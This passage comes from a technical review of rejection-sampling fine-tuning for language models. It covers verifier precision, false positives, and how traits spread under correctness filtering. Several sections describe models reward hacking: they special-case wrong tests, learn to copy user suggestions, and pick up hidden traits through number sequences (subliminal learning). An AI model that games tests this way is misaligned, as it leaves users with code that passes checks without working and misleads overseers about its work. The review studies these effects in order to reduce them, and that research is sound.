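With one attempt, the trained model does worse than the original, most clearly on DS-1000. It overtakes the original by the second attempt on the first two benchmarks and by the third on DS-1000. Across the three benchmarks, the original model failed all 200 attempts on 600 problems. The trained model solved 244 of these but failed to solve 37 others that the original had solved.

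The model trained and tested on the same problems here. When the researchers instead trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, pass@100 still rose by 7 to 17 points, so memorisation doesn't explain the gain. A higher temperature accounts for part of it. At temperature 2.6, the untrained model reached 91.0% on HumanEval+, about halfway to the trained model's score, but its passing programs were less varied in structure and its coverage fell at higher temperatures.

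Adding a correctness filter turns the method into a form of RFT. On the held-out problems, filtering raised pass@1 by 1.1 to 2.0 points over the unfiltered version. It barely changed pass@100 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and raised it by 3.2 points on DS-1000. The filter therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy while keeping the coverage. Gurung and colleagues' planned approaches made a similar trade-off.

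Kruszewski and colleagues control the same trade-off through the training objective, using a parameter α that moves it from the forward KL at 0 towards the reverse KL at 1. In their Lean experiment, α = 0.25 gave a pass@1 of 62.0% and a pass@256 of 88.5%, while α = 0.999 gave 71.7% and 81.5%. At α = 0.96, the model reached 69.6% and 86.0%, nearly GRPO's accuracy with the original model's coverage. This single good result could easily be luck, since the test set had 200 theorems and pass@256 was 81.5% at α = 0.97 and 83.5% at 0.98.

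Whether a model needs such a method depends on how varied its programs already are. Fithian and colleagues tested their method on nine models with HumanEval+. The six with the least varied programs gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points of pass@100, while some models with more varied programs lost coverage. Longer training can also undo part of the benefit. On MBPP+, the model had better coverage after two passes over the data than after three. All these results come from a single cycle of sampling and training, and the researchers caution that they don't show whether the method stays stable over repeated rounds.

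## How much does it matter if some of the accepted samples are wrong?

Wrong samples that pass the check reduce what a model gains from training. In the best-controlled experiment, the gain shrank roughly in proportion to their share of the data. Rejecting good samples by mistake barely reduced the gain, as long as each prompt had others to replace them. But models have improved even when trained on unchecked samples, because the sampling settings alone can give a model something to learn.

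### How a wrong solution passes

A false positive is a completion that the verifier accepts although its answer or reasoning is wrong. The simplest kind is a lucky guess. On a question with five options, a model that reasons badly still picks the right one about 20% of the time. Errors can also cancel out or not affect the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. In another example, the solution finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value.

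Their annotators examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for final answers alone, and sorted the faults in its reasoning into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was performing an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In 21 cases, the model suddenly stated the right result after a confused derivation, which the researchers call a "miracle step".

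The model may have been able to produce some of these answers without reasoning. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. False positives may therefore be more common on a question with a thousand possible answers than the odds of a blind guess would suggest.

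Stronger models make such mistakes too. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right by unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than usual because the researchers chose questions of this kind. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models have far more false positives than specialised mathematics models on AIME problems, and that they skip more steps and make more logical errors.

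In programming, wrong samples are usually accepted because the test suite is weak. If no test includes an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can pass.

### Why hard prompts suffer most

Let r be the probability that an attempt reasons soundly and reaches the right answer, and g the probability that an unsound attempt reaches it anyway. The pass rate is then s = r + (1 − r) × g. Verifier precision, the share of accepted completions that are truly correct, is

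precision = r / [r + (1 − r) × g].

The table assumes that the answer in an unsound attempt is a blind guess, so g is 0.5 for true-or-false questions, 0.2 for questions with five options and 0.001 for questions whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

| Sound attempts (r) | Precision, true or false | Precision, five options | Precision, 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98% | over 99.9% |
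| 50% | 67% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 98% |

Hard prompts have the largest share of accepted answers that are correct by luck, and drawing more samples per prompt makes this worse. A model that can only guess at a five-option question will get at least one right answer in eight tries 83% of the time.

Within a prompt, the first-correct rule neither favours nor avoids false positives, but it gives more weight to hard prompts, where false positives make up a larger share of accepted completions. With equal numbers of the table's three kinds of five-option question and eight draws per question, the dataset is 82% sound if every accepted completion is kept and 69% sound if only the first is kept.

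A model can learn from data that contains many lucky guesses. In the STaR experiments, GPT-J started at 36.6% accuracy on the five-option CommonsenseQA questions. If its unsound attempts were blind guesses, it reasoned soundly on about 21% of the questions, and about 43% of the first accepted rationales were lucky. Training still nearly doubled its accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues nevertheless blamed lucky guesses for the poor results they got at higher sampling temperatures.

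### Certified reasoning on true-or-false questions

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tested self-training on true-or-false logic puzzles, where the right answer is easiest to guess. Each puzzle, taken from the PrOntoQA dataset, has a list of assumptions, such as that every dog is a mammal, and a statement to judge true or false. They ran two rounds of STaR with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which attempted 200 problems. Training on every solution with the right answer brought no meaningful improvement.

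Poesia and colleagues then gave the model a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates the puzzle's assumptions into a formal language. Each time it is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem prover works out which conclusions follow, and the model must choose one of them. With this tool, one round of training on all solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80%. Some of those solutions still ended in a guess after a few valid steps. When the researchers kept only solutions that the prover had certified all the way to the answer, accuracy reached 86%.

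The fairest comparison is between 80% and 86%, because both models used the tool. The tool can't guarantee that the model translated the puzzle correctly, but a mistranslation usually left the model unable to reach any conclusion. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions.

Uncertified solutions sometimes helped. Poesia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to similar puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from standardised exams. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% after training on solutions written without LogicGuide, and to 65% after training on solutions written with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much stronger model, so a larger share of its right answers probably came from sound reasoning.

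### A strict check and a lenient one

More recent experiments have varied the verifier while holding the amount of data fixed. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for the game engine Godot. They started with 111 reference projects from ten families of games. The model then wrote eight projects for each training brief. A program ran each one in Godot without a display and accepted it only if the engine exited normally and reported no errors reading the code or loading files.

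Zhou and colleagues added up to two accepted projects per brief to the training data, retrained from the base model and repeated the process. They tested the resulting models on 25 briefs from four other families of games. The share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the final share averaged 43.7%.

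They also ran the first round with a lenient check, which opens the project and quits but doesn't treat code errors as fatal. It accepted 887 of the first model's 888 projects, but only 73 of them launched cleanly. The table compares adding these accepted projects to the 111 reference projects with making other additions.

| Added training data | Clean launches on new families |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
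| 67 projects that passed the strict check | 13.6% |
| 67 projects that passed the lenient check | 8.6% |
| 8 projects that passed the strict check | 11.3% |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |
| 67 strictly checked projects from a later round's model | 22.4% |

The lenient check erased the first round's gain. Of the 67 projects it accepted, 54 were broken. Training on just eight working projects gave a better result, so the broken ones apparently hurt training. Zhou and colleagues report only one training run with the lenient check, but the strict version's first-round result varied by less than a point between seeds, so a 5-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

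Developers want a game that follows the brief as well as launching cleanly. A separate judge that read only the brief and the code found that before self-training, 5.0 of every 100 projects did both, and after three rounds, 14.4 did. Clean launches grew faster, so the share of launched projects that followed their brief fell from about 57% to about 34%. The strict check is precise about launching, but passing it became a less reliable sign that a game does what its brief describes.

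### What each wrong program costs

To measure the effect of precision more exactly, Zhou and colleagues used introductory programming problems from APPS, which have unit tests. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 300 existing solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 test problems. They then built five datasets, each with 1,300 programs written by the model. The datasets covered the same problems and differed only in the share of programs that passed every test. The results are averages over 23 training seeds.

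| Share of correct programs | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if proportional to that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

In this experiment, a dataset that was half correct gave about half the gain of a fully correct one. The researchers deliberately added programs that had failed, whereas a real verifier lets through wrong programs that pass its checks. Near misses may do less harm. In a related comparison, training on programs that passed at least half of their tests but not all raised accuracy by 2.11 points, against 5.15 for fully correct programs. Training on programs that had valid syntax but failed their tests lowered it by 0.10 points.

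A verifier can also reject correct programs. To measure the effect of that error, Zhou and colleagues drew 48 programs per problem and built datasets of 944 programs, keeping the number for each problem the same across datasets. Discarding three quarters of the correct candidates before filling the dataset changed accuracy by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63. Replacing a quarter of the dataset with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.58 points.

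A follow-up shows that the wrong programs are themselves harmful, so deleting them without replacement would have been better than keeping them. Training on 708 correct and 236 wrong programs gave a score 2.17 points lower than training on 944 correct ones. Training on the 708 correct programs alone gave a score only 0.91 points lower than training on all 944, and that difference could be due to chance.

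This result is encouraging for rules that keep few samples per prompt. The first-correct rule already discards most correct completions from easy prompts, so it matters little if a strict verifier rejects some of them first. But the experiment kept the number of programs per problem fixed, so it didn't measure the effect of losing a prompt altogether. If a verifier accepts only a quarter of correct completions, a prompt's effective pass rate falls from s to s/4. With eight draws, coverage then drops from 99.6% to 66% at a pass rate of 0.5, and from 34% to 10% at 0.05. Drawing about four times as many samples makes up for this.

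The result also doesn't show that one correct program per problem is as good as several. The first-correct rule keeps only one sample per prompt, so a false positive leaves that prompt with no correct solution. At 75% precision, this would happen to a quarter of the kept prompts, compared with 0.4% if four samples were accepted per prompt and their errors were independent. Zhou and colleagues varied the overall share of wrong programs, so their results don't show whether it does extra harm when some prompts have only wrong solutions.

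Extra sampling also helps only with a strict check. Going from eight to 32 draws per problem added 1.62 points when programs had to pass every test. It added only 0.31 points, which could be chance, with a looser check that accepted programs passing at least half their tests but not all. Eight draws with the strict check beat 32 with the looser one by 1.78 points.

These findings apply to RFT, which leaves rejected programs out of the data. RL instead lowers the probability of rejected programs. When Zhou and colleagues used RL, wrongly rejecting a quarter of correct programs damaged training at least as much as wrongly accepting a quarter of incorrect ones.

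### Why unchecked samples should teach nothing

A short calculation shows what to expect if nobody filters the samples at all. Averaged over everything a model writes, the SFT update is zero:

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

As derived earlier, the average over correct completions alone is ∇ log s. Correct completions make up a share s of the total, so the average over wrong ones must be −[s / (1 − s)] × ∇ log s for the two to cancel. If a share π of a prompt's training examples is correct, the average update is therefore

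[(π − s) / (1 − s)] × ∇ log s.

The update is at full strength when π, the fraction of accepted samples that are correct, is 1. It is zero when π equals the model's pass rate, as it does for unfiltered samples, and it makes the model worse when π is below the pass rate. A dataset that is 75% correct would help on a prompt the model solves half the time and hurt on one it solves 90% of the time.

The calculation covers only the first training step, and it underestimates the gain in the APPS experiment. With a pass rate of 0.204, data that is 25% correct should give about 6% of the full gain, but it gave 26%. The calculation also assumes that the samples come from the model's unaltered distribution. A developer who changes the sampling settings trains the model on a different distribution, even without a filter.

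### Apple's simple self-distillation

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) fine-tuned models on their own solutions without checking whether the programs worked. They drew one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points in pass@1.

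The samples differed from the model's usual output in temperature and truncation. Truncation excludes unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Zhang and colleagues call a position in a program a "lock" if only one token makes sense there, such as the variable name that a formula requires. They call it a "fork" if several tokens lead to workable programs, such as one that starts a loop or one that starts a recursive call. Locks need a low temperature to avoid errors, while forks benefit from a higher one.

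Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 98% and the next two have 0.5% each. At a fork, three good tokens have 60%, 20% and 10%, and poor ones share the rest. The developer samples at temperature 2, keeps the three most likely tokens, and then applies top-p at 0.8. At the lock, the right token alone exceeds 80%, so top-p discards the other two and the right token is always chosen. At the fork, all three good tokens remain, with probabilities of about 50%, 29% and 21%. A model trained on these samples makes fewer mistakes at locks and varies its choices more at forks. Raising the temperature when the model is in use can then vary its choices at forks further without bringing back the mistakes at locks.

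Changing the original model's temperature didn't achieve this, as its accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried. They mainly varied temperature, so a better decoding rule might close some of the gap. The size of the gain also depends on the settings. In a separate search over training and test temperatures, their best run reached 49.7%.

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that correctness wasn't driving the gain, because they trained a model on a deliberately bad dataset. They sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Many others turned into gibberish partway through. The trained model still reached 48.1%, provided that truncation removed unlikely tokens at test time. This score is the best of several checkpoints and temperatures on the same benchmark, so it somewhat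 overstates performance, but neighbouring settings scored within a point or two.

Zhang and colleagues compared training on unchecked samples with no further training, while Zhou and colleagues compared correct programs with wrong ones. Their results are compatible, because unchecked data can be better than no data and still worse than checked data.

The gains also seem to have different sources. Even a wrong program can teach a model which tokens to avoid, but unchecked data doesn't show which programs work. Gurung and colleagues' gains from varied but incorrect solutions can't have come from working programs either. The starting models also differed, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct probably had more unused ability for better sampling to bring out than a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 300 solutions.

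A fair test of the method has to keep the altered sampling settings. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) adapts the method to coding agents as a baseline, using both successful and failed attempts, but samples at temperature 1 and top-p 1. By the calculation above, those settings should leave the model almost nothing to learn from.

### Checked and unchecked samples side by side

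*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) compares filtered and unfiltered samples most directly. There was no answer key, so the model checked its own solutions in three stages. It guessed the question from the solution to see whether the solution matched the original question, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was complete and correct. In the strictest version, each stage ran five times and a solution had to pass every time. Lee and Liang kept the first solution that passed for each question. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, sampled at temperature 0.8.

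| Benchmark | Original | Unchecked | Checked, 1 draw | Checked, 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 60.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 55.1% | 60.4% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 41.9% |

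In programming, unchecked samples made the model slightly worse, while checked samples improved it even with a single draw per question. In mathematics and science, unchecked samples already helped, and checking helped further only with more draws. Lee and Liang explain that a strict check on a single draw leaves too few examples. They had also removed incomplete solutions from the unchecked data, which may account for part of its benefit.

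The quality of the check mattered too. With eight draws, asking the model five times whether a solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points on the two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 8.4 points for the three-stage check.

Lee and Liang also compared keeping only the first accepted solution to each question with keeping all of them. On the same two benchmarks, keeping the first gained 8.4 points and keeping all gained 4.9. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems, but keeping the first also gained more on four validation sets, 5.0 points compared with 2.7. Keeping one solution per question probably left a larger share of wrong solutions in the dataset, so if the result is more than chance, the better balance between easy and hard questions must have outweighed the higher error rate.

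Failed attempts can also contain useful parts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a coding agent on another model's runs and uses a critic to exclude harmful steps from the loss. With failed runs included in this way, the agent solved 32.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 30.9% when trained on successful runs alone.

Small differences like these can easily come from the randomness of a training run. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions, filtered by either an answer key or a majority vote among eight samples. The vote was right about 77% of the time. On 60 AIME problems, accuracy rose 1.8 points in the only answer-key run and changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in the three vote runs. On another set of 175 problems, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three answer-key runs and changed by +4.0, −2.8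 and −1.0 points in the vote runs. The answer key was more dependable on that set, but comparing just one run of each could have shown a gap anywhere from about 2 points to nearly 10.

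## Which unwanted habits survive a correctness filter?

A correctness filter removes an unwanted habit only to the extent that the habit occurs with wrong answers. Habits that don't affect correctness stay as common as before, and habits that help the model pass become more common. A developer can also filter out the habit itself, but this can fail too. In one experiment, a model trained on programs that never cheated on their tests cheated more after training, because the researchers had sampled the programs with one prompt and trained on them with another.

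### How filtering changes a habit's frequency

Consider any trait that a completion either has or lacks, such as apologising to the user or leaving the answer unchecked. For one prompt, let q be the share of completions with the trait, s1 the pass rate of those completions, and s0 the pass rate of the others. A draw has the trait and passes with probability q × s1, and it passes without the trait with probability (1 − q) × s0. The trait's share among correct completions is therefore

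q × s1 / [q × s1 + (1 − q) × s0].

The table applies this to a trait that starts out in 20% of completions.

| Effect of the trait | Pass rate with it | Pass rate without it | Share of correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Helps | 0.6 | 0.4 | 27% |
| Hurts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Always passes the check | 1.0 | 0.4 | 38% |

The last row could describe programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. The same shares apply under the first-correct rule.

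The filter multiplies the odds of a trait by s1/s0, the pass rate of outputs with the trait divided by the pass rate of outputs without it. On easy prompts this ratio is close to 1 unless the trait is very harmful. If a sloppy habit lowers the pass rate from 0.95 to 0.90, filtering only reduces its share from 20% to 19%. The effect can compound over several rounds. If a helpful trait raises the pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6, both rates stay the same on fresh prompts, and the model learns the new odds each round, the trait's share grows from 20% to 27%, 36% and 46% over three rounds.

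A trait can also become more common across a dataset without improving correctness on any single prompt. Suppose a model jokes in 40% of its completions for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 and in 10% for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, for an average of 25%, and that jokes have no effect on correctness. Jokes then appear in 37% of the examples if the developer keeps every correct completion, and in 29% under the first-correct rule with eight draws per prompt. A model that learns from the prompt when to joke will keep joking at the same rate on each prompt, but one that ties joking less closely to the prompt may start joking more everywhere.

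### Copying suggestions that are often right

Biologists have a general version of this calculation, the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let ω be a completion's probability after training divided by its probability before. For any trait that depends only on the text,

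change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, trait).

In an ideal round of RFT on a prompt with pass rate s, ω is 1/s for correct completions and 0 for wrong ones, so the change is Cov(correct, trait)/s. For the helpful trait in the table this is 0.032/0.44, or 0.073, which again takes the share from 20% to 27%. Real training doesn't produce these weights, because the model generalises from its examples in ways the filter doesn't control. The equation still holds for whatever weights result, but a developer can measure them only after training, so Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

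The researchers call it "trait hitchhiking" when a trait spreads or shrinks although the reward doesn't target it. To demonstrate it, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. In different runs, the suggestion was correct between 10% and 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured how far its answers moved when they changed the suggestion.

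Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Training with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, had almost no such effect. In the formula, the pass rate of copying equals the accuracy of the suggestions. Copying spreads if that rate is higher than the model's pass rate without copying, and a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess among four options.

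A better verifier wouldn't have prevented the copying, because every rewarded answer was correct. The experiment used GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely and draws new samples after each update. RFT would keep the same correct answers, so it should favour copying too, but a few rounds of RFT give the habit less time to build up. A model that could already do the sums would also gain little from copying.

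*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) develops a broader theory of which training pressures make traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward. The formula above shows why this could also happen in RFT. A habit that multiplies its odds by 1.2 on every kind of problem gains more overall than one that doubles its odds on a tenth of them. This assumes that what the model learns on one kind of problem carries over to the rest, a condition also raised in discussion of the blog post *Physics of RL*. The theory and its tests concern RL, so the strength of the effect in RFT is unknown.

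RL and RFT should differ most on traits that don't affect success. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* considers two ways of doing a task that earn equal reward, such as writing the same code while feeling happy or distressed. In its simulations, whichever way is more likely at the start can become even more likely during RL. RFT ideally leaves the odds of the two ways unchanged, although in practice they can drift, as described earlier.

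### What a preference for short solutions brings with it

As the bakery example showed, ranking by length also favours traits that go with short solutions. Suppose the developer keeps the shorter of two correct completions. If a share q of the correct completions have some trait, and a completion with the trait is shorter than one without it with probability w, the trait's share among the kept completions is

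q² + 2q(1 − q) × w.

The first term covers pairs in which both completions have the trait, and the second covers mixed pairs. At w = 0.5 the share stays at q.

Filtering for correctness and preferring shorter completions can have opposite effects on the same habit. Suppose 20% of completions skip the final check of the answer, and skipping it lowers the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.45. The correctness filter reduces the share of these completions to 18%. Suppose also that when one correct completion skips the check and another includes it, the one that skips it is shorter 70% of the time. Keeping the shorter of two correct completions then raises the share to 24%, which is above the original 20%. Whether this harms the model depends on how often the check would have caught a mistake on new problems.

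### Reward hacking after every hack is gone

If a filter rejects every completion that shows the unwanted habit, s1 and the habit's share of the dataset are both zero. Training on that dataset can still make a model show more of the habit, as Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found in one case in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*.

They used simple programming problems whose prompts listed a few test cases, one of them deliberately wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which they counted as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that satisfies the check but not its purpose. They sampled programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and 28% of those programs were hacks.

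They then drew ten completions per problem to find ones that weren't hacks, and used a language model as a judge to remove any hacks that remained. Azarbal also checked many samples by hand and removed two or three special-cased programs the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by a program that wasn't a hack.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these examples reduced hacking on new problems of the same kind when the leading prompt was kept during training, but significantly increased hacking when the prompt was removed.

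A likely explanation is that the filter removed hacks but left in plenty of reasoning about how to satisfy faulty tests. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. One task was to return the largest of three numbers, but a test expected 10 when one of the numbers was 30. The model reasoned that it might need to return the first number in some cases to satisfy the test, but then wrote a correct program.

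An invented example shows how this could increase hacking. Suppose the model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its completions under an ordinary prompt and 50% under the leading one. It hacks in 40% of completions with this reasoning and 2% of those without it, which gives hack rates of 5.8% under the ordinary prompt and 21% under the leading one. Suppose also that 45% of the filtered examples contain this reasoning, and that the trained model then reasons this way in 45% of its completions. Even if training on honest programs halves the hack rate both with and without this reasoning, the trained model hacks 9.6% of the time. This is lower than the original 21% under the leading prompt but higher than the original 5.8% under the ordinary one.

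Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples without the leading prompt. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates, hacked less. Every model hacked more when trained without the leading prompt than when trained with it. The effect carried over to models that hadn't written the examples, which suggests that much of it comes from what the reasoning says, which any model can learn from, rather than from hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini.

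One reader of the post objected that the filter might have left mostly problems where hacking doesn't come naturally, so that even a model inclined to hack would solve them honestly. Azarbal replied that with ten draws per problem, they could often find an honest program even where hacks were common. Another reader suspected that the judge had let hacks through. Besides the manual checks, Azarbal pointed to an earlier version of the experiment that found the same effect without a judge, because the model only chose between two given programs.

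The experiment most likely to settle the cause, training a model on the programs without the reasoning, is still missing. Several readers asked for it, and some expected the effect to disappear. Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. She also predicted that if a filter halved the number of reasoning texts that mention tests, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

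The setting is also narrow, with one type of task, 146 examples and a prompt that openly invites cheating. All the examples came from that prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when such examples make up a small part of a larger dataset. The researchers also didn't test whether much longer training on honest programs would eventually reduce hacking, as one reader expected. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models reward hack.

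### Sampling with one prompt and training with another

An ordinary RFT pipeline avoids this problem because it uses the same prompt for sampling and training. But several methods described earlier deliberately change the prompt between the two. STaR deletes the correct answer from the prompt after the model has written a justification for it, FAILFORGE deletes a debugging guide, and Gurung and colleagues delete the planned approach. In each case the developers want the model to behave without help as it did with help. The dataset can also retain other effects of the help, and a correctness filter removes only those that lead to wrong answers.

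Gurung and colleagues filter out mentions of the hidden instruction, but by design, the instruction still influences the rest of the text.

The same trick can also help the developer. Azarbal has since described a method called recontextualization, which samples completions from prompts that discourage misbehaviour, pairs them with more permissive prompts, and reinforces the model on the result. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour. The method modifies RL, but an RFT developer could swap the prompts in the same way before fine-tuning.

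### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Filtering the reasoning for suspicious content may not be enough either, because one model can pass a trait to another through text that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A student model, which is a second copy of the original, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining outputs without the instruction. After training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

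In this version, the teacher and student have the same parameters, so the student trains on its own outputs from a different prompt. Other versions use a teacher fine-tuned from the same base model as the student.

The trait can last for several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) starts with a model trained on text about owls, followed by a line of ten successors, each trained on number sequences from the model before it. Keywords for the trait appeared in 100 of 180 answers in the first generation and 38 of 180 in the tenth, compared with none of 300 from the original model. A measure of the models' internal activity declined more slowly than the keyword counts, so the counts could miss part of what remains.

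Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is too fragile to be a reliable channel. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The rank of the added matrices sets the number of added parameters. In one test, the untrained model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters.

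The effect also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in the student's training and testing. When the researchers left the system prompt out, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. This is less reassuring for RFT, because developers often train with the same system prompt that users' conversations will have. The dependence on LoRA matters more, since it suggests that a developer who uses full fine-tuning faces little risk. But that result comes from open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

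Subliminal learning requires a difference between the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it. When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples with the same prompt and settings, the average update is zero, as shown earlier, so no hidden trait should grow. A difference arises when developers restart from the original model each round, as in STaR and ReST-EM, or retrain a base model on the outputs of its RL-trained descendant, as in the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline. If the later model has picked up an unwanted trait, restarting may not remove it completely. The number-sequence experiments make this plausible, but they don't test it on verified solutions.

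### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The reasoning in STaR's hinted examples also often can't be faithful, because the model was given the answer before it started writing.

The answer filter is also much weaker when the prompt contains the correct answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts use unsound reasoning and that, without the answer in the prompt, sound attempts pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. Filtering then cuts the unsound share from 50% to 18%. With the answer in the prompt, nearly every attempt ends with the right answer whatever its reasoning, so the unsound share stays near 50%.

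The trained model won't necessarily reason backwards from an answer. It no longer sees a hint, and it writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can still influence the answer. It might learn a real derivation from a justification that was originally written backwards, or it might settle on an answer early and learn to write a persuasive justification for it. Mang and colleagues' small model could often produce the right answer without any reasoning, which shows that the second possibility is realistic.

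Alex Turner, who suggested the idea behind the reward-hacking experiment, takes its result as evidence that training strengthens the internal computations that led to an output, not just the output. One reader replied that the result supports a weaker claim, that training on a line of reasoning makes the model write similar reasoning more often. A training step makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the text, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced it. This is clear with hinted examples, where the original computation used the answer in the prompt. Once the developer has deleted the answer, the model has to produce the text in some other way.

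No one seems to have directly tested how hinted reasoning affects faithfulness. Crowdworkers in the STaR study ranked rationales by how convincing they were, but a rationale can be convincing without being faithful. Researchers could train one model on hinted solutions and another on an equal number of unhinted solutions to the same problems, then interrupt or alter each model's reasoning to see whether its answers change. Any effect would probably be easier to detect with STaR's CommonsenseQA dataset than with its GSM8K dataset, which had hardly any hinted examples.

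## How does this compare with reinforcement learning and with copying a stronger model?

RL trains on the model's own attempts, as RFT does, but usually also lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Distillation, or copying a stronger model, trains on that model's text instead. When RFT draws fresh samples often enough, its accuracy comes close to RL's, though the model's outputs lose variety sooner. Distillation can teach a model to do things it almost never does by itself, but it tends to damage the model's other abilities more. RFT can also damage them if it makes several passes over a fixed set of samples.

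### What happens to a wrong answer

REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method, weights each completion's SFT update by its reward. RFT with fresh samples at every step is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and STaR approximates this scheme. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) classifies RAFT the same way. With this setup, keeping every correct completion raises the pass rate itself, while keeping one per prompt raises something closer to its logarithm, as derived earlier.

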